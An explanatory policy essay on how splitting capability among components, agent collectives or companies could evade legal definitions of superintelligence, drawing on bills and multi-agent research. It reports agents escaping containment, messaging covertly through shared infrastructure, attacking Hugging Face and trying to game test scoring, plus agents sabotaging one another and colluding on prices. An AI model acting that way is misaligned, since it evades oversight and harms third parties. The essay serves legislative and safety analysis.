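# Decomposition and aggregation loopholes in legal definitions of superintelligence

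## What does a system-level definition of superintelligence say?

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses "superintelligence" to mean an artificial intelligence (AI) system that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Most writers rank it above artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, describes AGI as about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains, and superintelligence as far beyond that. President Donald Trump has used the word more loosely. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

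By 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A ban has to define what it bans, and drafters have mostly chosen a system-level definition, which tests whether one identified AI system has a given property.

If several systems meet the definition of superintelligence only when working together, a developer could stay outside the law by splitting the capability among components, agents or companies and leaving someone else to combine them. A developer might also train a model that meets the definition only when someone runs it with enough computing power.

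Drafters can respond in four ways. An aggregation clause counts separate items together when deciding whether they meet a threshold. An anti-evasion clause forbids or disregards arrangements made to avoid the rule. An effects-based definition depends on the effects AI has or could have, regardless of its structure. An input threshold limits resources such as training operations or chips instead of testing capability. How much each of these helps depends on the wording of the definition it is meant to fix.

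### Models, systems, scaffolds and collectives

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, but only when a program loads it and passes it the input. Engineers usually use "system" to mean the model together with that program and any filters and tools that come with them.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. It can change what a model can do without changing its weights. A model that would answer a question and stop in a plain chat window may work on one problem for hours if a scaffold lets it keep notes in a file, run code and try again after a failure. The extra work uses inference-time compute, which is computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it.

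A component is any model, program or tool that does part of a larger task. When a task has several components, one often acts as the orchestrator, which assigns subtasks to the others and combines their results.

An agent is a model whose scaffold lets it act towards a goal over many steps, and an agent collective is many agents that work towards common or linked goals, whether or not they share a model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, and that they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. An engineer could count these as over a thousand agents, as one collective, or as however many models the agents ran on. A statute has to choose its unit of assessment, which is the thing the legal test applies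 to.

### S. 2938: three characteristics, all required

On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress, where it has the number S. 2938. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bans no kind of AI outright. It does, however, contain a worked-out definition of superintelligence: "artificial intelligence that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of" three characteristics. In paraphrase, the AI can enable a device or software to

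1. work by itself, and work well, for long periods in open-ended settings and with broad goals;
2. match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning;
3. potentially change or improve its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The words "all of" make this test narrow. A product with only two of the characteristics falls outside it, however strong it is in both, so a developer can avoid the definition by removing just one.

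In the bill's definition of superintelligence, the three characteristics must belong to "artificial intelligence", which the bill defines separately as "technology that enables a device or software" to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The bill also defines an "AI system" as a "particular model, program, or tool", but the definition of superintelligence does not use that term.

If the unit were a particular model, program or tool, an assessor would check each product separately for all three characteristics, and three products with one characteristic each would all fall outside the definition. In ordinary English, however, several models and the software that links them are a "technology". If together they enable some piece of software to do all three things, the definition appears to be satisfied. Courts often presume that a legislature uses different terms to mean different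 things, which favours this wider reading.

The narrower reading also has a fair case. Each characteristic begins with "The AI", which suggests a single identifiable thing that has all of them. S. 2938 requires the testing programme to help Congress judge the potential for "controlled AI systems to reach artificial superintelligence", which most naturally treats superintelligence as a condition of an individual system. The wider reading also lacks a clear limit. Machine learning as a whole is a technology, and nobody would call the entire field a superintelligence because one program built with it runs for weeks and another rewrites itself. The bill does not specify the unit that must have the characteristics, so a court would have to imply one. A developer's lawyer would have plenty of room to argue, because the wider reading fits the definition's own words better while the narrower reading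 fits the provisions around it.

Even "AI system" may be broader than it looks. A scaffold that calls five models is itself a program, so it could count as a "particular" program. The question would then be whether the models are part of that program or only tools it uses.

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" may extend the definition to a product that needs only a short piece of connecting code to gain the characteristics it lacks. The developer could reply that connecting a product to other products creates a new thing and modifies nothing inside the original. The bill defines neither "easily" nor "modified".

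A developer would gain nothing under S. 2938 itself by winning this argument, because no duty in the bill depends on the definition of superintelligence. The duties apply to developers of "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must take part in the testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They may not release a system until they comply, and the fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day. The bill addresses superintelligence only by having the Department of Energy study it and prepare options for dealing with it, including nationalisation. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

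### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Nearly a year later, on 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which used much the same wording and proposed prison sentences. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, described the legislation as "forthcoming". The following account of its wording is based on the sponsors' summary and press reports.

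Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence as an AI system whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people in "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or one that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. That is very close to the second characteristic in S. 2938. The first and third have gone. A system would no longer need to run for long periods or to modify itself, so a developer could not escape by leaving either ability out. On the unit of assessment, though, the summary is the tighter of the two. It refers to "an artificial intelligence system", in the singular, where the older bill has "artificial intelligence". (A second limb, on the ability to disempower humanity, has "AI systems" in the plural.)

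When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, reports gave a different test. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes "a system that exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call describes AI that exceeds human cognition across domains.

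If those reports are right, the wording changed from "match or exceed" to "exceed". Hastings-Woodhouse uses "AGI" for a system that matches people across a wide range of domains, so by that usage the summary would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. On the day the summary appeared, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had urged the Senate to create an AI agency, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the proposal "clearly goes too far". He could accept a temporary pause but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. Under the "exceed" wording, a firm whose best system only equals human experts would not need to split anything up to avoid the ban.

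The change from "a broad range" to "most" matters more for decomposition. If three models each exceed people at a different twenty of sixty kinds of intellectual work, none of them exceeds people at most of the sixty. But twenty kinds could well be a broad range, so the earlier wording might cover each model by itself. With "most", a developer knows what fraction of the list each model has to stay under. People could also dispute the list, because dividing human work into finer or coarser categories changes what counts as most of it.

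Press reports paraphrase the bill, so they leave open exact wording that matters here, such as whether "can easily be modified" survived into the later text. Other provisions of the bill could cover a divided system. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reported that the bill separately bans systems that show any one of six "precursor" traits, and the sponsors promise penalties for circumvention in their summary.

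The Senate version is now numbered S. 5493, according to Reason's link to the official text. ABC News considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills that have not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of this bill and S. 2938 would have to reintroduce them. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason quotes Casar calling it a priority that might even attract Republicans. The drafters of such a bill would face another form of the unit problem, because they would have to decide whether a system that improves a different system is improving itself.

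### Five elements, and how a developer can exploit each

A system-level definition specifies a unit of assessment, a property, a threshold, a time of testing and a responsible person. S. 2938 is inconsistent about the unit of assessment, which is sometimes "technology" and sometimes a particular product. Sanders and Casar chose the system as the unit in their summary.

The property is what the unit must have, which in both texts is cognitive performance. S. 2938 adds autonomy and self-modification. In remarks that appear in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar has also described superintelligence quite differently, as AI so powerful that "it goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". That description would include a mediocre program that nobody could switch off but exclude a brilliant one that people could control.

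The threshold is how much of the property a system needs to meet the definition. Both texts set it by comparison with human performance and by the number of domains. The comparison with human performance is contested. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, treats intelligence in AI as something other than a single linear quantity, so even the most capable system may fail at an obvious task.

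S. 2938 sets no time for testing whether a system meets the definition, such as the end of training or the day of release. Its only indications of timing are the present tense of "exhibits" and the phrase "can easily be modified", which refers to possible future changes. By contrast, its test for advanced systems depends on how much computing power was used in training. The bill's definition of computing power also includes the resources used to deploy and run a model, but those resources do not count towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

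The responsible person is the one who must comply with the law. S. 2938 places its duties on a person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system, and its deployment rule covers only access outside the developer's custody. The Sanders and Casar proposal would forbid any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. Neither S. 2938 nor the summary of the Sanders and Casar proposal settles who has developed the whole system when one company makes the parts and another combines them.

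Each way of avoiding a system-level definition works mainly on one of these elements.

| Way of avoiding the definition | Element it exploits | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Split the capability among specialised components | Unit of assessment; also the property, where the law requires several traits at once | Every component lacks something the definition requires |
| Spread the work over many agents | Unit of assessment | Each agent stays below the line and only the collective crosses it |
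| Cross the line only in use | Time of testing | The model passes at release, then gains a better scaffold or more inference-time compute |
| Divide the work among companies | Responsible person | No company makes, owns or sells the whole |
| Stop just short | Threshold | The system equals people where the law says "exceed", or beats them in slightly under half of all domains |

### An invented example

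A developer could use several of these at once. Suppose a firm called Ardley has three products. The first is a planner that can pursue a broad goal for weeks without supervision, but it knows little about any subject and does worse than a competent person in most of them. The second is a set of twelve expert models that together cover most domains. Each outperforms human specialists in a few fields, is useless in others, and stops after answering a question. The third is a code-rewriting tool that can alter its own code and any connected software without asking, in ways that could disable an off switch. It works for a few minutes at a time and can only program. Each training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but the runs add up to more than that.

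Ardley sells each of the three products through a separate affiliate. The affiliates are under common control, meaning that the same person or company owns or directs them. An unrelated customer buys all three products and writes a scaffold of a few hundred lines to join them. The planner becomes the orchestrator. It breaks the customer's goal into subtasks, sends questions to the experts and calls the tool when part of the system needs rewriting. The combined system runs for weeks, outperforms people in most domains and can modify itself.

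If S. 2938 applies its definition to one "particular model, program, or tool" at a time, nothing that Ardley sells is a superintelligence, and the twelve expert models don't have even the second characteristic unless they count as one. If the definition covers any "technology", the customer's assembled version has all three characteristics, and the planner may be a superintelligence by itself if a few hundred lines of code count as an easy modification. On either reading, the bill would place no duty on Ardley, its affiliates or the customer unless the Department of Energy could add the training runs together.

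## Can specialised components that each stay below the threshold exceed it together?

The simplest way to split a superintelligence is to give each component some of the traits the legal definition requires, so that only the assembled whole has all of them. Some traits carry over to the whole easily. If one component can rewrite code, a system that can call it can do so too. Breadth is harder, because an orchestrator has to choose the right component for each task. Endurance is also harder, because a system that works for weeks has thousands of chances to make a mistake that ruins all its later work. Whether the split works therefore depends partly on how much ability can come from the way the parts are joined, and on how capable the orchestrator has to be.

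### General capability from bounded services

The idea that many bounded AI systems can together provide general capability comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It describes a growing collection of services instead of the single goal-pursuing agent that writers on superintelligence had mostly pictured. Each service would have a bounded job, such as translating text, designing aircraft, coordinating other services or building new ones.

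Drexler treats every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of that space. If a request falls in a gap between services, it goes to a slower and more expensive service that can train a new system to fill the gap. Together, the services can cover a broad range of tasks even if each one is narrow. Engineers could match tasks with services by describing both as lists of numbers and picking the service whose numbers are closest to the task's. Drexler notes that the retailer Alibaba already recommended products in a similar way, across billions of items and customers. He concludes that once the services are integrated and can extend themselves, they are general artificial intelligence.

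Drexler was concerned with safety, and he thought bounded services would be easier to inspect and control than one powerful agent. But his design also describes a general AI with no general component, so each service could pass the test under a law that assesses one product at a time.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post whose author had discussed the model with Drexler several times, poses the dilemma that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent. A developer trying to avoid a legal definition faces much the same choice, since strong components may meet the definition by themselves and weak ones may not be very capable even when combined.

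Drexler answers that complex work already depends on dividing labour, which is how organisations do things that no individual can. A single system that performs a complex task must divide the work internally in the same way, where nobody can see the divisions. He also accepts that someone could use the services to build a dangerous unified agent.

A single large language model can translate, write code and plan, so the "specialised" components of many current products are a general model with narrow instructions. An assessor who removed the instructions would find the general model, so a developer who wants every component to fail a test of generality has to limit the models themselves.

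In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately build AI systems from bounded agents, for safety. They call an agent bounded, relative to a set of goals, when limits on its information, design, resources or permissions stop it from achieving all of them perfectly. A calculator is bounded relative to the goals of doing arithmetic and proving theorems, for example, because it can do only the first. In the systems they propose, each agent has a narrow scope and communicates with the others through channels that people can monitor. In a company's assistant, for instance, no single agent would have all three of access to private data, access to untrusted web pages and unrestricted contact with the outside world.

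Hyland and colleagues accept that splitting a system into bounded components has drawbacks. The components provide less general capability for the same computing power, and the overhead of coordinating them can outweigh any savings. A single agent may do better when a task needs one shared context or a long chain of reasoning. But they count it as an advantage that splitting a system may reduce a developer's duties under the EU AI Act, whose heaviest obligations fall on general-purpose models. A developer may therefore divide a system to follow safety advice, to avoid a law, or both, and the system could look the same in each case.

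### A million steps without an error

Hyland and colleagues draw much of their case from firms, markets and living organisms. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested the idea with language models. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier researchers had found that leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

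Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent received the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned its move and the new position, which a program passed to the next agent. No agent saw the rest of the history, so earlier steps could not confuse it.

For every move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of the others. It threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text) or in the wrong format, because both were often signs of muddled reasoning. All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning before it answers. On single moves, small models like this one made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models, and gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost for the whole job among the proprietary models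 compared. The system made every move correctly.

This bears on S. 2938, whose first characteristic is the ability to work well for long periods. The system in the experiment made a million moves, although each agent made only one. Its ability to keep working came from how the agents were arranged, so an assessor who tested gpt-4.1-mini by itself would not have found it.

The experiment is weak evidence about superintelligence. People supplied the strategy, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to study the execution of a plan separately from the insight needed to make one. The agents were also not specialists, since they all used the same model. A court might therefore regard what an engineer calls a million agents as a single system making repeated attempts.

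In a smaller experiment, agents split multiplication problems into simpler ones themselves, voting on how to do it, and then combined the answers. They solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is some evidence that small models can both plan a task and carry it out, though the methods for multiplying large numbers are well known.

Meyerson and colleagues present this kind of decomposition as a less risky way to get the benefits of superintelligence. It might also be legal under a ban that tests each model separately.

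### Shared mistakes

Voting makes a large difference because even rare errors add up over many steps. If a component gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose three components vote on every step and the majority wins. The vote fails only when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to about 99.7%, even though none of the components has improved.

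The voting rule in the Hanoi experiment is stricter, requiring a lead of k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance of completing s steps is [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ. With 99% accuracy per vote, the system would solve the 20-disk puzzle about 34% of the time with a lead of three and about 99% of the time with a lead of four. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains practical for long tasks.

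Meyerson and colleagues also show why the pieces have to be small. If an agent produces many steps at once, two correct answers have to match over the whole sequence, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps.

All of this depends on the components making different mistakes. The table shows the majority of three again, now assuming that some share of each component's errors is common to all three.

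| Share of errors common to all three | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| 1% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 61% |
| All | 37% |

Adding more voters would barely help. If 10% of errors are common to every voter, the chance of success would still be about 90% even with an unlimited number of voters.

Meyerson and colleagues found shared mistakes in their data. If errors were independent, they expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. They found many more such steps when they accepted long or badly formatted answers. One step took 18 votes to settle. In the samples they printed from that step, the wrong answers contained the same illegal move, which came from mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer still won, but on a task with less uniform steps, one such shared error could be enough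 to ruin the result. They suggest using different models to make errors more independent. That would also spread the system over more products, which would suit a developer trying to avoid a system-level definition.

Another limit, which matters more for superintelligence, is that voting only works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a component produces a brilliant answer once in a hundred attempts, that answer will lose the vote to its ordinary ones unless something else can recognise it. Voting can make a system reliable at things its components usually get right, but performance beyond the best people has to come from something other than voting.

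### One model plans, another writes the code

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divided a much more open-ended kind of work, AI research, between two agents to measure how well a model chooses and interprets experiments separately from how well it writes code. The Researcher, the model under test, described experiments in words and drew conclusions from the results, but could not run the experiments itself. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reported back.

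Each of the eight research tasks had a limit of 40 hours of computing on the chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who took the Researcher's place and worked with the same Coder. The best human attempt at each task set the baseline. A model that reached the same result with half the computing time would score 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 with the same Coder, so the difference comes from the Researcher.

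It is less clear which component had the capability to do the research. Opus 5.5 supplied the advantage over human experts, but in this set-up it could not have produced any result without the Coder. The Coder was also more than a simple tool, since Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when it did the whole job alone, not far below the best human attempts. An assessor would therefore attribute the superhuman margin to Opus 5.5, but the ability to carry out the research to the pair. A definition has to specify which of these the assessor must determine.

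Splitting the work did not measurably reduce performance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it filled both roles as separate agents and 0.80 as a single agent, a difference well within the margin of error. The split version cost about $190 a run instead of $101, partly because it included extra models to monitor the exchange. Many developers would pay nearly double the running cost if that were all it took to avoid a ban. But a capable general model filled both roles, so the result provides little evidence about whether truly narrow components would do as well.

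The weakest Researchers also show how much performance depends on the component in charge. GPT-3.5 proposed about 400 experiments a run, and the monitor rejected more than half of them. It scored 0.01 even with a strong Coder. The test's rules made this worse because the Coder was supposed to leave research decisions to the Researcher. In an ordinary product, a strong coding agent could fix a weak plan itself.

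### Does the orchestrator have to be general?

A superintelligence may be hard to divide, mainly because something has to direct the parts. Given an unfamiliar problem, an orchestrator has to work out what expertise it needs, ask each expert a sensible question, notice when their answers conflict and judge whether the result is any good. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* argues against Drexler that combining bounded modules to handle new tasks would itself take a broad understanding of the world. On that view, the developer has moved the generality into the orchestrator rather than dividing it.

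Hyland and colleagues concede part of this. They warn that a fully general orchestrator with unrestricted access to information and tools would have "reintroduced the monolith at a higher level". They also accept that open-ended science, complex strategy and work that combines several fields may be hard to break up. They propose using several orchestrators with narrow mandates that check one another. Drexler would likewise treat coordination as one more set of services. He adds that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow job. For example, a translation system could know a great deal of chemistry and history but only translate.

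The experiments suggest that the answer depends on how much of the plan already exists. In the Hanoi experiment, a simple program could pass work from one agent to the next because people had already decided how to solve the puzzle. Plenty of valuable work, such as processing tax returns, may be similar. Research is different, and scores in TasteVal varied greatly with the model used as the orchestrator. A superintelligence that outperforms people in most domains would have to do both kinds of work, so with current technology its orchestrator would probably have to be a strong general model. Neither experiment showed narrow components under a narrow orchestrator outperforming people across most domains.

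If the objection is right, a definition could cover the orchestrator alone. Assessors could test only that component and would not need rules for testing combinations. This would be simple if the orchestrator itself had to outperform people in most domains, because the existing definitions would already cover it.

An orchestrator can be general without being superhuman, just as a hospital director doesn't have to operate better than the surgeons. If it were merely competent in each field, it could leave the superhuman work to specialised components, and would itself fall outside any definition that requires a system to exceed human performance. To cover it, drafters would need a lower threshold for systems that direct other systems, which could also cover many AI assistants already on sale. That threshold still wouldn't apply when the orchestrator is human, as in TasteVal, where experts directed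 the Coder themselves.

If the objection is wrong, the orchestrator could be a matching table or a few lines of code, and each expert could be superhuman in its own field and useless elsewhere. A law that tests components separately would then cover none of them, however low its threshold for orchestrators. Drafters would have to assess the components together or regulate something other than their individual abilities.

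The Ardley example depends on whether a planner that knows little about any subject can direct twelve experts. If the objection is right and it can't, Ardley would have to train a broader planner to make the assembled system work, and a test aimed at orchestrators might detect that planner. If the experts can recognise which questions belong to them, the weak planner may be good enough, and testing Ardley's products one at a time would not show whether they exceed the threshold together.

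## When do many AI agents count as one system?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, and quality superintelligence thinks better. Collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. Its members don't have to be remarkable individually. Bostrom expected such a group to do best on problems that can be split into parts, which members can work on in parallel and check separately. He wrote that the group could be loosely or tightly integrated, and that the most tightly integrated version might amount to a single mind.

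A ban on superintelligent "systems" would fairly clearly cover a set of specialised components with a central orchestrator. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a loose collective of agents, whose members may be interchangeable and may join or leave while the work goes on.

### Ten thousand copies

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The other three are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves AI. The paper uses "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence would reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time.

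They set the bar this high expressly to avoid distinguishing individuals from collectives, and add that one superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies of a model. That high bar is sensible for a research report, but a legislature could not adopt it as easily.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each about as good as a competent professional in most fields. If each copy is assessed separately, it matches people but does not exceed them, so it falls outside the "exceed" wording that press reports gave for the Sanders and Casar bill. If all 10,000 copies are assessed together and compared with one person, the group easily exceeds that person, but so would any large accountancy firm. If the group is compared with 10,000 professionals, the result is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues give some reasons to expect the copies to do better, since they could share what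 they learn almost without loss. One copy could in effect talk to all the others, so the group would need fewer layers of management. But the same copies might well fall short of what an entire research field achieves in ten years.

A drafter therefore has to choose a human comparator as well as a unit. S. 2938 compares AI with human cognitive performance but doesn't specify how many humans. Under the DeepMind comparator, a single model could beat every living expert, one at a time, and still fall short. However high the threshold, the drafter would also need a rule for which running copies belong to the system that an assessor is testing.

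### What groups of agents have done

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents took 11 days to write a version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

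The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which statements depend on which others, so an agent can look up what is ready to prove. A researcher occasionally told them what to do first. The agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a larger repeat of the experiment. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. Anthropic gave them a head start by providing a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 minor results from the first proof.

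A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in up to 28,700 agent-hours, which would take a single agent more than three years. Under a legal test with no time limit, a single agent that could keep track of its work for that long might be as capable as the whole team, but only the team would pass a test with a one-week limit. Neither S. 2938 nor the sponsors' summary of the Sanders and Casar bill sets a time limit for the comparison with people.

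Anthropic built that team on purpose, but nobody at OpenAI assembled the group of agents behind the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on security tasks and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through shared software infrastructure. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents later joined the attack.

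The agents also developed something like management. While active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But in the period METR studied, the group did not achieve its main aim, a general way to fool the test's scoring. METR had difficulty telling how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Its investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and they suspected that these agents exaggerated how well coordinated the activity was.

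Under S. 2938, Anthropic's whole team of agents could be one AI system if a scaffold counts as a "particular program". At OpenAI, the evaluation software started the agents, but they connected themselves to each other, so they might count only as separate agents under a definition that requires a program containing the group.

### When a group does worse than one agent

Both cases involve unusually large groups, and companies don't often publicise teams that achieved nothing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. In the second, an orchestrator directed them. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

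Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent. In finance, for example, a single agent averaged 0.349 and the best kind of team averaged 0.631, a gain of 81%.

| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
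|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work with many tools | −11% | +6% |
| System administration and similar computer tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software faults | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The overall average was −0.3%, or about zero. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while teams split these steps into separate jobs and used up their budget on messages. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks.

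These results fit Bostrom's expectation about problems that break into parts. They are less helpful on how far a large collective could go, because the teams had no more than four agents and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The budgets were also equal, which suits an engineer deciding how to spend a fixed sum, but a developer trying to stay outside a ban might be willing to spend ten times as much on an inefficient team.

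Later work has tried larger groups, with mixed results. In the app-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent had the least text to process in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups. A group can still be capable when each of its agents has to process a lot of text.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 cooperating agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the team processed about four times as much text and was free to choose where to search. In the parts of the code that both methods covered, they found flaws at a similar rate for the same effort. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so most of the flaws the team found were ones the separate agents had missed.

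In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options after each agent had received some of the facts. Groups using the best model chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents tended to focus on facts they all knew and neglect those that only one of them knew.

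The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to a group's capability. A rule that added agents together would overrate the Minecraft teams, but testing only one agent would underrate the finance teams. An assessor has to decide which agents belong to the group, then test the group as it works in practice.

### Five tests of unity

A law could treat agents as one system if they have the same weights, are under common control, share a goal, or communicate. It could also look for functional dependence, meaning that the result needs the combined work of several agents. These tests often give different results for the same group of agents.

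| Test | Copies of one model in one company | Agents of different companies trading in a market | Agents in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | One system | One system if the companies use the same model | Two systems, one for each model |
| Common control | One system | Separate systems | One system with tens of thousands of members |
| Shared goal | One system if they have the same job | Separate systems, unless they collude | One system of about 700, if the goal is the attack |
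| Communication | One system if they exchange information | One system, if offers and prices are messages | One system of about 1,200 |
| Functional dependence | One system if the result needs several of them | Arguably one system, since no trader can make a market alone | Probably one system, of uncertain size |

**Shared weights** are the easiest to check, because an inspector can compare two files. Copies of a model also behave surprisingly alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one project at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. Such agents might act together without communicating.

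Copies of the same model can also work against each other. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another, including by locking each other out of a computer. The outcome varied by model, and copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce in 98% of runs. Even if agents later reach a truce, it would be odd to call them one system while they are sabotaging each other.

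A shared-weights test groups far too many agents together when a model is popular. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The test would put those agents in the same system as every customer's copy, but not in the same system as the 95% of attackers that ran on an internal research model. A developer could also avoid the test by retraining each copy slightly, so that no two files match.

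**Common control** is a test lawyers already use, and ownership leaves records. It is quick to apply to a company's copies of one model, but it is crude. Under this test, a bank's fraud detector and the program that plans its canteen menus would count as one system, even if they were unconnected.

Between companies, a common-control test can make the opposite error and treat agents that coordinate as separate systems. Anthropic had three to eight agents act as competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started agreeing on minimum prices almost at once. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. If different companies owned such sellers, the test would never group them together. Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence might emerge from an economy of trading agents that nobody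 designed, which the test would also miss.

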